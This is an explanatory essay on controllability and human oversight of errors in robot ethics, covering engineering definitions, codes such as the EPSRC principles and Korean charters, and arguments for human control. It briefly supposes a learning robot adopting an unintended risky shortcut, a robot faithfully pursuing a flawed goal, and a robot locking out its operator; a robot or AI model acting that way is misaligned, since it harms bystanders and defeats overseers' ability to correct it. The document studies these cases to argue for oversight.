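# Controllability and human oversight of errors as ethical requirements in robot design

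## What do control, tolerance and error mean for a robot?

Robot ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with how people design, sell and use robots. Its codes commonly require that people be able to control a robot, that the robot's errors stay within set limits, and that somebody watch for and correct any remaining errors. "Control", "tolerance" and "error" also have exact meanings in engineering, but these don't always fit the needs of a code of ethics. For example, a robot can be controllable in the engineering sense even if nobody in the room can stop it.

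### What counts as a robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. An actuator turns energy into motion and is usually a motor. Autonomy here means the ability to do the intended task based on sensing and the machine's current state, without a person stepping in. So a robot senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out with a body, then senses again. A remote arm that only copies a distant operator's hand movements doesn't meet this definition, and ISO calls it a robotic device.

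An invented robot will help explain the other terms. It has wheels and one arm, and it brings meal trays to the residents of a care home. It moves at 0.5 metres per second, a slow walking pace. It runs on a learned controller, which is control software that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It has a stop button on its body. The care staff watch it, but they also have other work to do. ISO classifies this kind of machine as a service robot because it does useful tasks for people. The draft of the next edition of ISO's dictionary, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), also calls this build a mobile manipulator, meaning an arm on a moving platform.

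### Why a physical error differs from a wrong answer

*Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph on machines that act in the world, gives the example of an AI system that can explain correctly how to pick up a glass but cannot estimate the glass's weight or tighten its grip at the first slip. A reader can ignore a wrong explanation and ask again, but a wrong grip can spill hot soup on someone's lap. The monograph describes the difference in terms of resets: a developer can restart a simulated run from a saved state, while a physical system generally has no exact and easy way to return to an earlier state. Spilled soup can be mopped up, but a frail resident who breaks a hip may never walk unaided again.

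Control also depends on timing. At 0.5 metres per second, the tray robot reaches a resident half a metre away in one second. A carer at the far end of the corridor cannot intervene in that time, and a carer standing beside the robot might not manage to either. *Physical AI* notes that a correct estimate can be useless for control if it comes too late, and the same is true of a correct human judgement.

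The person who gets hurt may also have had no part in using the robot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes between the party who delegates a task, the operator who approves, monitors or takes over on that party's behalf, and the people whom the system affects. In the care home, the management delegates and the staff operate. A visitor who steps out of a resident's room into the robot's path has done neither, and never agreed to any risk. Zhu and Cai argue that such people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

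Zhu and Cai also point out that software can do lasting damage without a body, since one short call from a program can affect a bank's or hospital's live systems. But a wrong answer on a screen usually does harm only after a person has read it and acted on it. A robot acts without that pause unless a designer builds one in.

### Two senses of controllability

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards, published the specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. The 2023 draft takes its definition of control from engineering, where it means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with what was expected, and correcting it when the two do not match. A thermostat does this, as does a carer who sees the tray robot heading for a wet patch of floor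 and steers it away.

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. A robot's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as position, heading and speed, and its inputs are the commands to its motors. If the tray robot has a separate motor for each of its two drive wheels, it can get to any spot on an open floor, facing any way. It cannot slide sideways, but it can reach a spot beside it by turning, driving forward and turning back. If both wheels are rigidly connected to a single motor, the robot is not controllable, because it can roll forward and back but never change its heading.

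The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced a test of controllability for linear systems around 1960. Such a system follows the equation $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the state, a list of $n$ numbers, $u$ is the input, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state and the input each affect the state's rate of change. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix $[B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$, which roughly means that the inputs can move the state in every independent direction. For a robot that rolls along a straight corridor, with position and speed as its state and acceleration as its input, $n = 2$ and the columns are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The rank is 2, so the robot is controllable.

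That test does not involve a person. The inputs can all come from the learned controller, so a robot with a locked casing and no stop button can still pass.

In the ethical sense, a robot is controllable if an authorised person can see what it is doing, change it, stop it or take over in time to make a difference. The single-motor robot that cannot turn, and so fails Kalman's test, might be controllable in this sense, provided it halts when somebody presses the button. The two senses overlap because the person needs some input that quickly brings the robot to a safe state, a condition in which it presents no unacceptable danger. A stop button does not help if the brakes are too weak to stop the robot in the distance that remains. For the tray robot, a safe state means standing still with the arm lowered. Standing still while holding a pot of tea over a bed would not be safe. The ISO/IEC draft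 counts any uncertain state as unsafe.

ISO/IEC's usage lies between the two. In the 2024 specification, the controller is "a human or another external agent", so a supervising computer would qualify. Codes of ethics generally call for a person in that role. One reason is the worry about a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Another is meaningful human control, which requires that the machine respond to people's reasons and that its actions trace back to someone who understands it.

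### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, an "error" is anything that goes wrong. Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, usually citing *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the defect or other cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is wrong behaviour that is visible from the outside.

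Suppose that steam from the lunch trays leaves a greasy film, the fault, on the tray robot's distance sensor. Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant while the robot stands on its charger, because it has no effect there. When the robot sets off down the corridor, its software records 2.0 metres of clear floor, although a resident's walking frame is 0.8 metres ahead. This wrong distance is the error, and nobody in the corridor can see it. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot will reach the frame in 1.6 seconds, but the recorded distance implies four. The robot does not slow down, and the failure occurs when it hits the frame.

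Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues attribute this to the system's structure and its behaviour. The structure may include a second sensor whose reading of 0.8 metres overrides the dirty sensor's. The system's behaviour matters because a fresh reading may overwrite the wrong number before the software uses it, or the robot may turn into a bedroom and never enter that stretch of corridor. Designers can also add a safety function, a part used only to prevent harm, such as a bumper that cuts the motors on contact. The bumper would not prevent the collision here, but it might keep the resident from falling.

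Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A bad sensor reading is a failure to the firm that makes the sensor, because the sensor is the whole system it is considering, but an external fault to the developers of the navigation software. Two competent engineers can therefore give the same event different names, so it helps to ask which system each has in mind before deciding that they disagree.

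A robot can also fail while doing exactly what its specification requires. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe the job. If nobody wrote down that residents rest their hands on the bedside table, a robot that sets a tray on someone's fingers has failed even though it met its specification. This kind of fault is harder to locate in learned controllers, because the defect may be a gap in the training data, such as too few examples of walking frames, rather than a faulty line of code. Even in ordinary software, according to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults that survive development in large, complex programs act only under rare combinations of conditions and are very difficult to reproduce. A technician who checks the robot after a failure may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

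In a code of ethics, the "errors" that people should watch for in a robot are mostly failures, because those are what a bystander can see. In the 2004 vocabulary, an error is latent if no message or signal reveals it, and a carer can do nothing about a latent error. For her to intervene before the collision, the robot has to display the error, and she has to notice it and act within those 1.6 seconds.

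### Two senses of tolerance

In a workshop, tolerance is the permitted deviation of a part or a movement from its intended value. ISO's 2025 draft includes two measures that a tolerance can limit. Pose accuracy is the difference between the commanded position and orientation and the average of those the robot attains. Pose repeatability is how closely the attained positions and orientations agree with each other. If the tray robot must set a cup down 20 centimetres from the edge of a table, with a tolerance of 1.5 centimetres either way, one robot might land the cup at 21.0, 21.2, 20.9, 21.1 and 20.8 centimetres. Its average is a centimetre off, but every attempt is within tolerance. A second robot might land it at 18, 22, 20, 19 and 21 centimetres. Its average is exactly 20, but two of its five attempts are outside the tolerance.

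Tolerance in the ethical sense is how much risk people accept. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts or a standard allows in a given setting, given the benefit and the cost of reducing the risk further. Measurement alone cannot determine that level. A two-centimetre error hardly matters when a robot puts a plate on a wide table, but it matters a good deal when the robot puts a cup of scalding tea beside a resident with a tremor. The resident may also judge that risk differently from the manager who bought the robot.

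Avižienis and colleagues say that faults are unavoidable, so no system is ever totally safe or reliable. One of their definitions of dependability is the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent or more severe than is acceptable". Someone has to choose that acceptable level, and people sometimes revise their choice. In 1994, a new contract for AAS, an American air-traffic control project, raised the limit on complete outages from 3 seconds to 5 minutes a year. Avižienis and colleagues cite the case in discussing specification faults, as an example of a requirement that was too high to justify.

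A tolerance limit ties the two senses together. It states how far a robot's behaviour may deviate, or how often the robot may fail, before it must stop or its owner must withdraw it. Whoever writes "1.5 centimetres" into the specification has made a decision about risk, whether or not anyone discussed it as one. Engineers also use the term "fault tolerance" for something different, a system's ability to keep working correctly despite a fault, as when the second sensor's reading overrides the dirty one's.

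### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight means that people monitor a robot, approve or correct its actions, and review its errors. Writers on automation commonly classify it by the person's position relative to the robot's cycle of sensing and acting. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. For example, a carer is in the loop if the tray robot waits at every bedroom door until she taps "yes" on a tablet. A person on the loop watches the robot act and can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene while the robot acts, though someone may still review the records afterwards.

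A person can move between these positions without anyone intending it. The care-home staff are on the loop by design, but a carer who goes into a bathroom with a resident and shuts the door is out of it until she returns. A person's position also depends on what counts as an action. The carer who taps "yes" approves a delivery, but she cannot approve each swerve on the way because the controller adjusts the wheels far faster than anyone can tap a screen. She is therefore in the loop for the errand but out of it for the movements that could hurt somebody.

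A robot's operating mode also does not determine how much control or oversight a person has. In ISO's draft, a robot in autonomous mode carries out its mission without direct human intervention, but a carer may be watching the whole trip or the building may be empty. The semi-autonomous mode combines a person's commands with the robot's own program. The person may take over the steering, or the program may override those commands to avoid a collision.

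Zhu and Cai warn that an available takeover button is not proof of effective control. Somebody has to be near enough to use it and know that this is their job. The published ISO vocabulary describes an operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot. In the care home, the operator might be a shift leader in an office on another floor, while the person nearest the button is an agency nurse on her first day.

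## Which codes of robot ethics require human control?

The best-known code of robot ethics comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 science-fiction story "Runaround", which gives robots three laws. The first forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, to let a person come to harm. The second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

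Asimov's second law requires human control, but it places the entire duty on the robot and none on the designer or owner. It also gives every human being the same authority. In a care home, a visitor's order would count as much as the shift leader's, and the robot would have to obey a confused resident who told it to take everyone's lunch to the garden. None of the three laws deals with error, so they don't cover a tray robot that disobeys nobody but hits a walking frame because its sensor is greasy.

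### Moving the duty from robots to people

In September 2010, British experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences met at a retreat run by two public research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They wrote five rules for people instead of robots. These EPSRC principles went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published them in *Principles of robotics*.

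They dropped Asimov's laws partly for practical reasons. A robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and it can hardly understand every order when people themselves get confused by instructions. But their main reason was that the laws treat robots as if they were people. They saw robots as tools, so they thought any law has to bind the humans who design and use them.

None of the five rules in the principles requires that a person be able to stop or override a robot. The rules cover weapons, compliance with the law, safety and security, deception, and legal responsibility. Off-switches appear only once, in the commentary on the second rule, as an example of how designers might respect legal safeguards. That passage is about privacy, in the case of a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person around the clock.

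Boden and colleagues are more definite about who is to blame for errors than about how to prevent them. Their third rule requires design processes that assure safety, and the commentary mentions testing software to remove bugs, but they set no limit on how often a robot may fail. If a robot malfunctions and causes damage, they write, "a human will be to blame". Several people can share the fault, for instance when a design problem combines with a user's modifications. To give injured people somewhere to start, the group suggested a register of responsible persons, like the British one for cars, and mentioned schools and hospitals as places that might need it. The daughter of an injured resident could then look up who is responsible for the tray robot, but the register would not have helped anyone stop the robot.

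The group also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners give robots "self-defence" capabilities, such as built-in taser shocks. Its concern was theft and vandalism, but the deletion also matters for control because a person may have to grab a robot to stop it.

In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws that divide duties between people and robots. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) reproduces them. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans who work with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires a robot to respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles". The third lets a robot protect itself only if it also hands over control smoothly, so it may not protect itself by locking out its operator.

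Later codes on the same list vary a good deal. In February 2017, guidelines from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence made its members acknowledge their responsibility for keeping AI under control. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, demanded a "human-in-command approach" in December 2017. IBM's five principles of 2018 cover accountability, value alignment, explainability, fairness and users' data rights, with no separate principle on control. Human control is therefore a common but not universal requirement in these codes, and a code that makes people responsible for a robot does not necessarily require that they be able to stop it.

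### South Korea's charters

South Korea's government has been working on such codes since 2007. That March, the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy promised to complete a Robot Ethics Charter within the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007). The plan included user ethics and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. Kim Dae-Won, a professor at Myongji University, led a drafting team of 12 scientists, doctors, psychologists and robot developers. According to a 2007 AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the key considerations were keeping humans in control of robots, preventing illegal use, protecting the data robots acquire, and making sure people can identify and trace them. Kim said that military robots would need separate rules.

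It was unclear whether the charter would bind robots or people. *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), a news item in the journal *Industrial Robot*, described it as a set of rules for robots, similar to Asimov's laws, that included obedience to humans. But Kim told AFP that "robot ethics are part of human ethics". The draft supports both descriptions, since its fourth chapter requires robots to obey human commands and forbids them to hurt people, while other chapters give duties to manufacturers and users.

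The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008), as amended to 2016, defines an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that perceives its environment for itself, discerns circumstances and moves voluntarily. The tray robot would qualify. The Act defines a charter on robot ethics as a "code of conduct" for the people who develop, manufacture and use such robots, not for the robots themselves. The charter is meant to prevent harmful effects, "such as destruction of social order", and to ensure that robots improve people's lives. The Act's definition of the charter doesn't mention control or error.

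The Act also makes the charter optional, since under Article 18 the government "may" enact one. Yet Article 5 requires every five-year plan for the robot industry to cover how the charter will be put into practice. Ten years after the first draft, the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement was still promising a robot ethics charter, this time by 31 December 2017.

Legislators have since deleted large parts of the Act, including a chapter on robot investment companies, but have kept the charter provision. The version of 1 October 2025 still has an Article 18 on enacting the charter (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025). The enforcement decree of 7 May 2024 has one article on the charter's content and another on the composition of a robot ethics advisory committee (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024).

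In 2018 officials widened their attention from robots to AI in general. The Ministry of Science and ICT, the National Information Society Agency and the Information Culture Forum released guidelines and a charter for an "intelligent information society". Their four principles were publicness (roughly, service to the public good), accountability, controllability and transparency. Developers, providers and users were all expected to apply them.

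The Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, a private body, published a charter of 37 articles in October 2019. Jeong (2020), in *Legal review on the use of artificial intelligence robots*, summarises it as requiring that people make and use AI under human control and that developers not make AI that harms people. The charter, which also addresses consumers, treats a kill switch as essential, as Hwang and Park (2020) report in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, because an AI system can learn on its own and may not learn what its makers intended. The tray robot, for example, might learn from its deliveries that passing close to walking frames saves time. Nobody would have programmed that habit, and the manufacturer might not think to test for it, so somebody needs a way to shut the robot down when the habit appears.

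### What seven Korean charters cover

Hwang and Park compared seven Korean charters from 2007 to 2019 and sorted their provisions into 14 topics, four of which directly concern control and error. Final human control means that human decisions take precedence over an AI's judgement. The malfunction topic includes preparation for hacking. Monitoring after release means that sellers, developers and managers keep checking a product for defects and risks. Division of responsibility means deciding who is responsible for accidents.

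| Charter | Final human control | Malfunctions | Monitoring after release | Division of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Robot Ethics Charter (March 2007) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kakao Algorithm Ethics Charter (January 2018) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ethical Guidelines for Intelligence Information Society (June 2018) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Intelligent Government Ethics Guideline (December 2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
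| Charter of Artificial Intelligence Ethics (October 2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principles for User-Oriented Intelligence Society (November 2019) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ethical Guidelines for Self-driving Cars (December 2019) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Four of the seven charters cover final human control and six cover malfunctions, but only three cover both. The 2007 draft gives people final control over robots but has no provision for malfunctions. The charter of Kakao, the company behind Korea's leading messaging app, covers malfunctions but not final human control. Only two charters cover monitoring after release, the topic closest to the requirement that someone watch for and correct remaining errors. None of the 14 topics is a limit on how much error is acceptable.

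Controllability is one of the four principles that accompanied the June 2018 charter, yet Hwang and Park list nothing for that document under final human control. They also list nothing under responsibility, although accountability is another of the four. They may have coded only the charter's six chapters and not the principles. Or "controllability" may have meant the ability to contain a malfunction, which they did record. In either case, the name of a principle doesn't reliably indicate what a charter requires.

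The comparison also shows only whether a topic appears, so a passing mention counts as much as a detailed rule. It marks the self-driving guidelines "yes" for human control because of Article 1.1, which it also counts as their provision on discrimination and on human dignity. An article that covers all three topics is probably not very specific about who can take control of the vehicle.

### The European Parliament and UNESCO

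The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics goes into more engineering detail. The British group had set Asimov's laws aside, but the resolution's preamble treats them as directed at designers, producers and operators rather than robots, since nobody can convert the laws into machine code. The resolution also calls it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times. Its annex contains a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

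The engineers' code makes reversibility, the ability to undo an action or a series of actions, a necessary condition of controllability. This requires more than a stop button. A robot that carries trays can pick up a tray it has left on the wrong table, but it can't undo a soup spill. If the code is taken literally, the robot would count as uncontrollable whenever it carries hot liquid. The code makes more sense as advice to identify irreversible actions in advance and put the strongest safeguards around them.

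Under the model licence, designers should build in obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches) as far as reasonable design objectives allow. They should also analyse how predictable the robot and its users are together, including possible failures by either. The licence for users includes a reminder that a robot's perception, cognition and movement may be limited. The designer therefore provides the switch and the user has to know that the robot can be wrong, which is a more practical division of labour than most of the Korean charters seem to offer. The resolution was not binding, however, and Parliament was asking the European Commission to propose legislation.

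The principles in UNESCO's COMEST report on robotics ethics (14 September 2017) share the theme of human responsibility. COMEST, which advises UNESCO on the ethics of science and technology, had set up a working group on the subject in 2015. The report distinguishes deterministic robots, whose programs fix what they do, from cognitive robots, which can learn. The tray robot is cognitive because its controller is learned. The behaviour of such robots is harder to foresee, which makes it harder to decide who should have prevented it.

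### Are the codes too vague to matter?

The Korean robot industry was already complaining about vagueness in 2007. Min Young-Gi, a manager at an association set up by robot manufacturers, did not oppose the charter but told AFP that the industry needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". His association was then taking part in a government project on software and technical standards, so he had a concrete alternative in mind and an interest in it.

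In the same report, Kim defended the charter by saying it was meant to help humans and robots coexist, "not to restrict the development of robotics". This did not address Min's objection that the charter would not tell manufacturers what to do. Kim had come closer to an answer that May. Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code* (2007) quotes him as saying that the move to a robotics society meant changing "our system and national mind". If a charter is there to prepare a society for robots, it is unfair to judge it as a technical guideline. Still, an engineer could not use it to find out how quickly the tray robot must stop.

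The British group claimed less for its principles, which it described as a contribution to debate, "not intended as hard-and-fast laws". The British Standards Institution later incorporated them into a more practical document, BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Robohub's *How do we regulate robo-morality?* (2016) calls BS 8611 the world's first ethical standard for the design, production, sale and use of social robots, and describes its guidelines for identifying ethical hazards and reducing the risks to acceptable levels. The standard came five years after the principles appeared online, and someone still has to decide what "acceptable" means for a given robot. But its history suggests that a vague code can be useful as a first draft of a more exact one.

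The charters' lack of enforcement is harder to defend. Hwang and Park judged that the Korean charters respond fairly well to the threat of lethal AI weapons, but noted that South Korea had been developing an armed robot for its border with the North since 2006. They suggest that this may be because the charters are not compulsory. For the 2007 draft, a simpler explanation is that Kim had excluded military robots from the start.

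Korean officials partly chose this arrangement. The government's AI ethics standards of December 2020 have no legal force, and one of their declared aims was self-regulation that would not constrain research or industrial growth. Some legislators wanted to write ethical principles into law. Asia Business Daily's *Basic Principles Must Be Established for Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported on a bill by assemblyman Lee Byung-hoon that would have added human controllability and preparation for malfunctions to the framework law on science and technology. Lee argued that existing laws concentrated on developing and promoting AI.

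Korean robot law has since become firmer, though not through the charter. The 2025 version of the robot Act has a chapter on outdoor mobile robots, with articles on safety certification, its revocation, and mandatory insurance. Judging by its title, that chapter would not apply to a robot that never leaves a care home. For AI in general, the government has continued to write principles. In August 2026 the Korean ministries jointly issued the *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), which offer common values for everyone involved in developing and using AI. The preface lists excessive reliance on AI and the weakening of human autonomy among its concerns.

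The Seoul law firm Anguk Law Offices takes the objection further in *Robots' Code of Conduct Must Be Coded by Design*, arguing that declaring ethical intentions does not produce ethical behaviour, so developers should engineer ethics into the software. The argument has some merit, because a charter will not slow down the tray robot, which reaches the walking frame in 1.6 seconds. But a robot cannot recognise every kind of harm or make sense of every order, which is the problem Boden and colleagues found in Asimov's laws. A developer can easily write code that cuts the motors when the bumper touches something, but nobody knows how to write code for "do no harm".

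## Why is controllability an ethical requirement and not only a technical one?

A care home might want a controllable robot for purely technical reasons, since staff can get more lunches delivered if they can redirect it. The home could trade away some of a technical feature, for example by accepting clumsier steering for a lower price. But the home owes an ethical requirement to somebody, here mainly the residents, and cannot trade it away on their behalf. There are four main arguments that controllability is an ethical requirement, and they don't all support the same kind of control.

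### The argument from harm

1. Designers cannot foresee every error that a robot will make among people.
2. Some of those errors will hurt people unless somebody corrects them.
3. Anyone who exposes others to such a danger owes them a means of correcting it.
4. Therefore, those who design and deploy a robot owe the people around it a means of correction.

Even careful engineering cannot make some machines fully predictable. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) discusses reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. One example is the software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. If a conference occupies floor 34 for a week, the software has to learn to leave idle lifts there, and unlearn this when the conference ends. Because it learns by trial and error, it cannot adapt without making some errors, so its designer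 has to permit them.

The tray robot's controller may have stopped learning before it left the factory, but it can still make errors that nobody expects. A neural network is a program that stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights. Matthias points out that nobody can tell what a network has learned by inspecting it. People can only give it test cases and watch the output. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, cite an experiment in which researchers changed a few pixels in a picture of a school bus. People could not see the change, but the network now classified the bus as an ostrich. Tests on ordinary photographs of buses would not have revealed this error.

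Correction can also come too late, as it would if the greasy sensor made the tray robot fail to detect a walking frame. According to Matthias, human supervision can be impossible because a machine processes information too fast or has better information than its supervisor. A carer who cannot prevent the collision can still stop the robot before it drives on into a fallen resident, and take it out of service before the afternoon round. Where even that would be too late, the argument supports slowing the robot or keeping people out of the corridor rather than improving the stop button.

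People still need to be able to control a robot that seldom needs correcting. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a set of design principles for human-shaped robots, calls robustness and reliability "ethical obligations" and argues that erratic behaviour can burden people mentally and emotionally even when it injures nobody. A resident who has twice seen the tray robot lurch may stop walking to the dining room. This is a good reason to treat reliability as more than a selling point. But *Humanoid Factors* also includes override rates among its ethical measures, which assumes that people can override the robot. A low rate is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the robot behaves well or that nobody is watching.

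*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how reliability and control depend on each other by comparing two systems that estimate a vehicle's position. One works 99% of the time but never detects its own failures, so the vehicle unknowingly relies on a wrong position 1% of the time. The other works 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures, so it fails undetected only 0.1% of the time ($0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$).

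Suppose these rates apply to each of the tray robot's trips. Over 1,000 trips, the first system would give a wrong position without warning on 10 trips and the second on one, but the second would also raise an alarm on 99 trips. The second system is safer only if the robot can halt safely and somebody comes to help, and staff in a short-staffed home may not welcome 99 interruptions.

### The argument from responsibility

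1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she could know the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. If nobody can predict or control a robot's behaviour, nobody meets these conditions for some of the harm it causes.
3. It is wrong to expose people to harm for which nobody can fairly answer.
4. Therefore, whoever deploys a robot must ensure that somebody has enough knowledge and control to answer for it.

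Matthias starts from how manufacturers and operators normally divide responsibility. The manual specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that continues to learn after delivery disrupts this division, because no manual can list everything it will do.

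Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to save its battery by galloping. It gallops through a flat, runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on. Matthias calls cases like this the responsibility gap.

Matthias called for changes in moral practice and legislation rather than concluding that people must keep control of such machines. He thought that society could not do without the machines and that expert supervision was often impossible or too expensive. The premise that it is wrong to leave a responsibility gap comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and argues that blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine would be unsatisfactory. Yet he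 thinks an army owes it even to its enemies that someone accept responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that act on something like their own ends, which the tray robot doesn't have. He says that weapons that merely steer themselves towards a target raise no new ethical questions. But the relatives' claim extends easily to a care home. If a resident breaks her hip, her daughter can also ask who was responsible and why it happened.

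Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical. By the same standard, the tray robot would be unacceptable if its design left nobody able to answer for most of its collisions, but not because of one freak fall.

He also considered requiring a human operator to approve each attack. He expected this remedy to be temporary, because the military pressures that favour robots also favour removing the person who slows them down. A care home that buys a robot to save staff time faces a milder version of that pressure whenever a carer has to stop what she is doing to approve the robot's action.

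One objection is that there is no responsibility gap, because an organisation can always answer for an accident. Companies already apologise, pay compensation and change their procedures after accidents that no single employee could have foreseen. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the machines do. The care home's director could sign such an undertaking before the robot's first delivery, so the daughter would know whom to ask.

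This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could ever be held responsible, but it may not be fair to blame the director for a collision she could neither foresee nor prevent. Araiza-Illan and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the responsibility gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is roughly the duty to prevent harm. The director's signature does a lot for public accountability, but it doesn't give her the means to prevent collisions. A prudent director would refuse to sign until she had a way to find out what the robot was doing and to have it stopped. So the blank cheque, if anything, gives a powerful person a motive to insist on control. Who must pay compensation is a separate, legal question.

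### The argument from autonomy and dignity

1. A person is entitled to a say in what others do to her body, her belongings and her daily routine.
2. A robot that she cannot refuse, redirect or stop takes away that say, even if it never injures her.
3. Therefore, those who deploy the robot owe her some control over what it does to her.

By this argument, the resident herself should have some control, because a stop button that only the carers can use doesn't help her if a carer has sent the robot into her bedroom against her wishes.

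Araiza-Illan and colleagues include dignity and autonomy among the rights that responsible robotics should respect. Their roadmap, whose subtitle begins "Promoting Human Agency", came out of a 2023 seminar of roboticists, philosophers and social scientists at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It describes autonomy as helping people act on their own interests and aspirations, individually and collectively. Like the British principles, it holds people morally responsible for a robot's behaviour.

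Getting rid of a robot is not as simple as uninstalling an app, because a robot still takes up space after someone turns it off. If a resident stops a robot carrying a tray while it is in her bedroom doorway, it blocks her way out. Control therefore has to include a way to move the robot once it has stopped.

Liu and colleagues add that a robot's level of initiative and authority should not undermine people's autonomy or dignity. Even a safe tray robot might do this, for instance by removing every tray at 12.45 whether or not the resident had finished eating.

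This doesn't give a resident a veto over everything the robot does. According to the roadmap, where interests compete, everyone affected should have sufficient reason to accept a robot's behaviour, even when it overrides their own interests. One resident's dislike of the robot is a good reason to keep it out of her room, but not a sufficient reason to stop everyone else's lunch.

A more ambitious dignity argument comes from the debate on weapons. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, decisions affecting people's lives, physical integrity and property should belong entirely to human operators. A machine leaves its target no chance to appeal to a shared humanity. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, rejects the related claim that autonomous weapons show a disrespect that accepted weapons do not, arguing that the distinction is illusory.

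The ethical argument for controllability is more convincing when it is about the power to refuse than when it treats a machine's decision as an insult in itself. An automatic door in a care home "decides" when to close on people, and hardly anybody finds this insulting. People also accept automatic lifts, but they would probably feel differently about one with no button to open the doors.

### The argument from fallible specification

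1. People have to state a robot's goals before they know every situation it will meet.
2. Some of those goals will turn out to be wrong or incomplete, and others will become wrong as circumstances change.
3. A robot that reliably pursues a wrong goal can keep doing harm without malfunctioning.
4. Therefore, somebody must keep the power to revise the robot's goals after deployment.

The robot that puts a tray down on a resident's fingers while meeting its specification is a simple example. In a less obvious one, Matthias imagines that lift software designed to minimise overall waiting time makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss a meeting. Matthias treats this as a failure to predict what a learning machine will do. But the goal may also be at fault, because overall waiting time can be low even when one person waits a very long time.

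Suppose the care home tells the tray robot to minimise the average delivery time for ten residents. One route gets lunch to nine of them in 4 minutes and to the tenth in 24, for an average of 6. Another route gets lunch to all ten in 7 minutes. The robot takes the route with the lower average, so the same resident gets cold soup every day.

If a robot serves a resident cold soup while doing exactly what its goal requires, no sensor or alarm would reveal a problem. The resident is the person most likely to notice. Stopping the robot would leave her with no soup, so she needs to be able to complain to somebody who can change its goal.

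The power to change a robot's goals is also a risk, since a hacker or a badly informed manager might replace a good goal with a worse one. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that remote software updates can significantly change how an autonomous vehicle drives. They want designers to settle who may modify a robot, and they want changes in remote software to be accountable and verifiable. The argument therefore supports giving identified people the power to revise goals and keeping a record of their changes. It also assumes that the robot will accept the revision, which researchers examine with formal models of shutdown.

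### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the kind of control that would prevent responsibility gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" was already popular in the debate on autonomous weapons, but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that having a human in the loop was clearly not enough, since that person may have too little information or too few options, or may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on.

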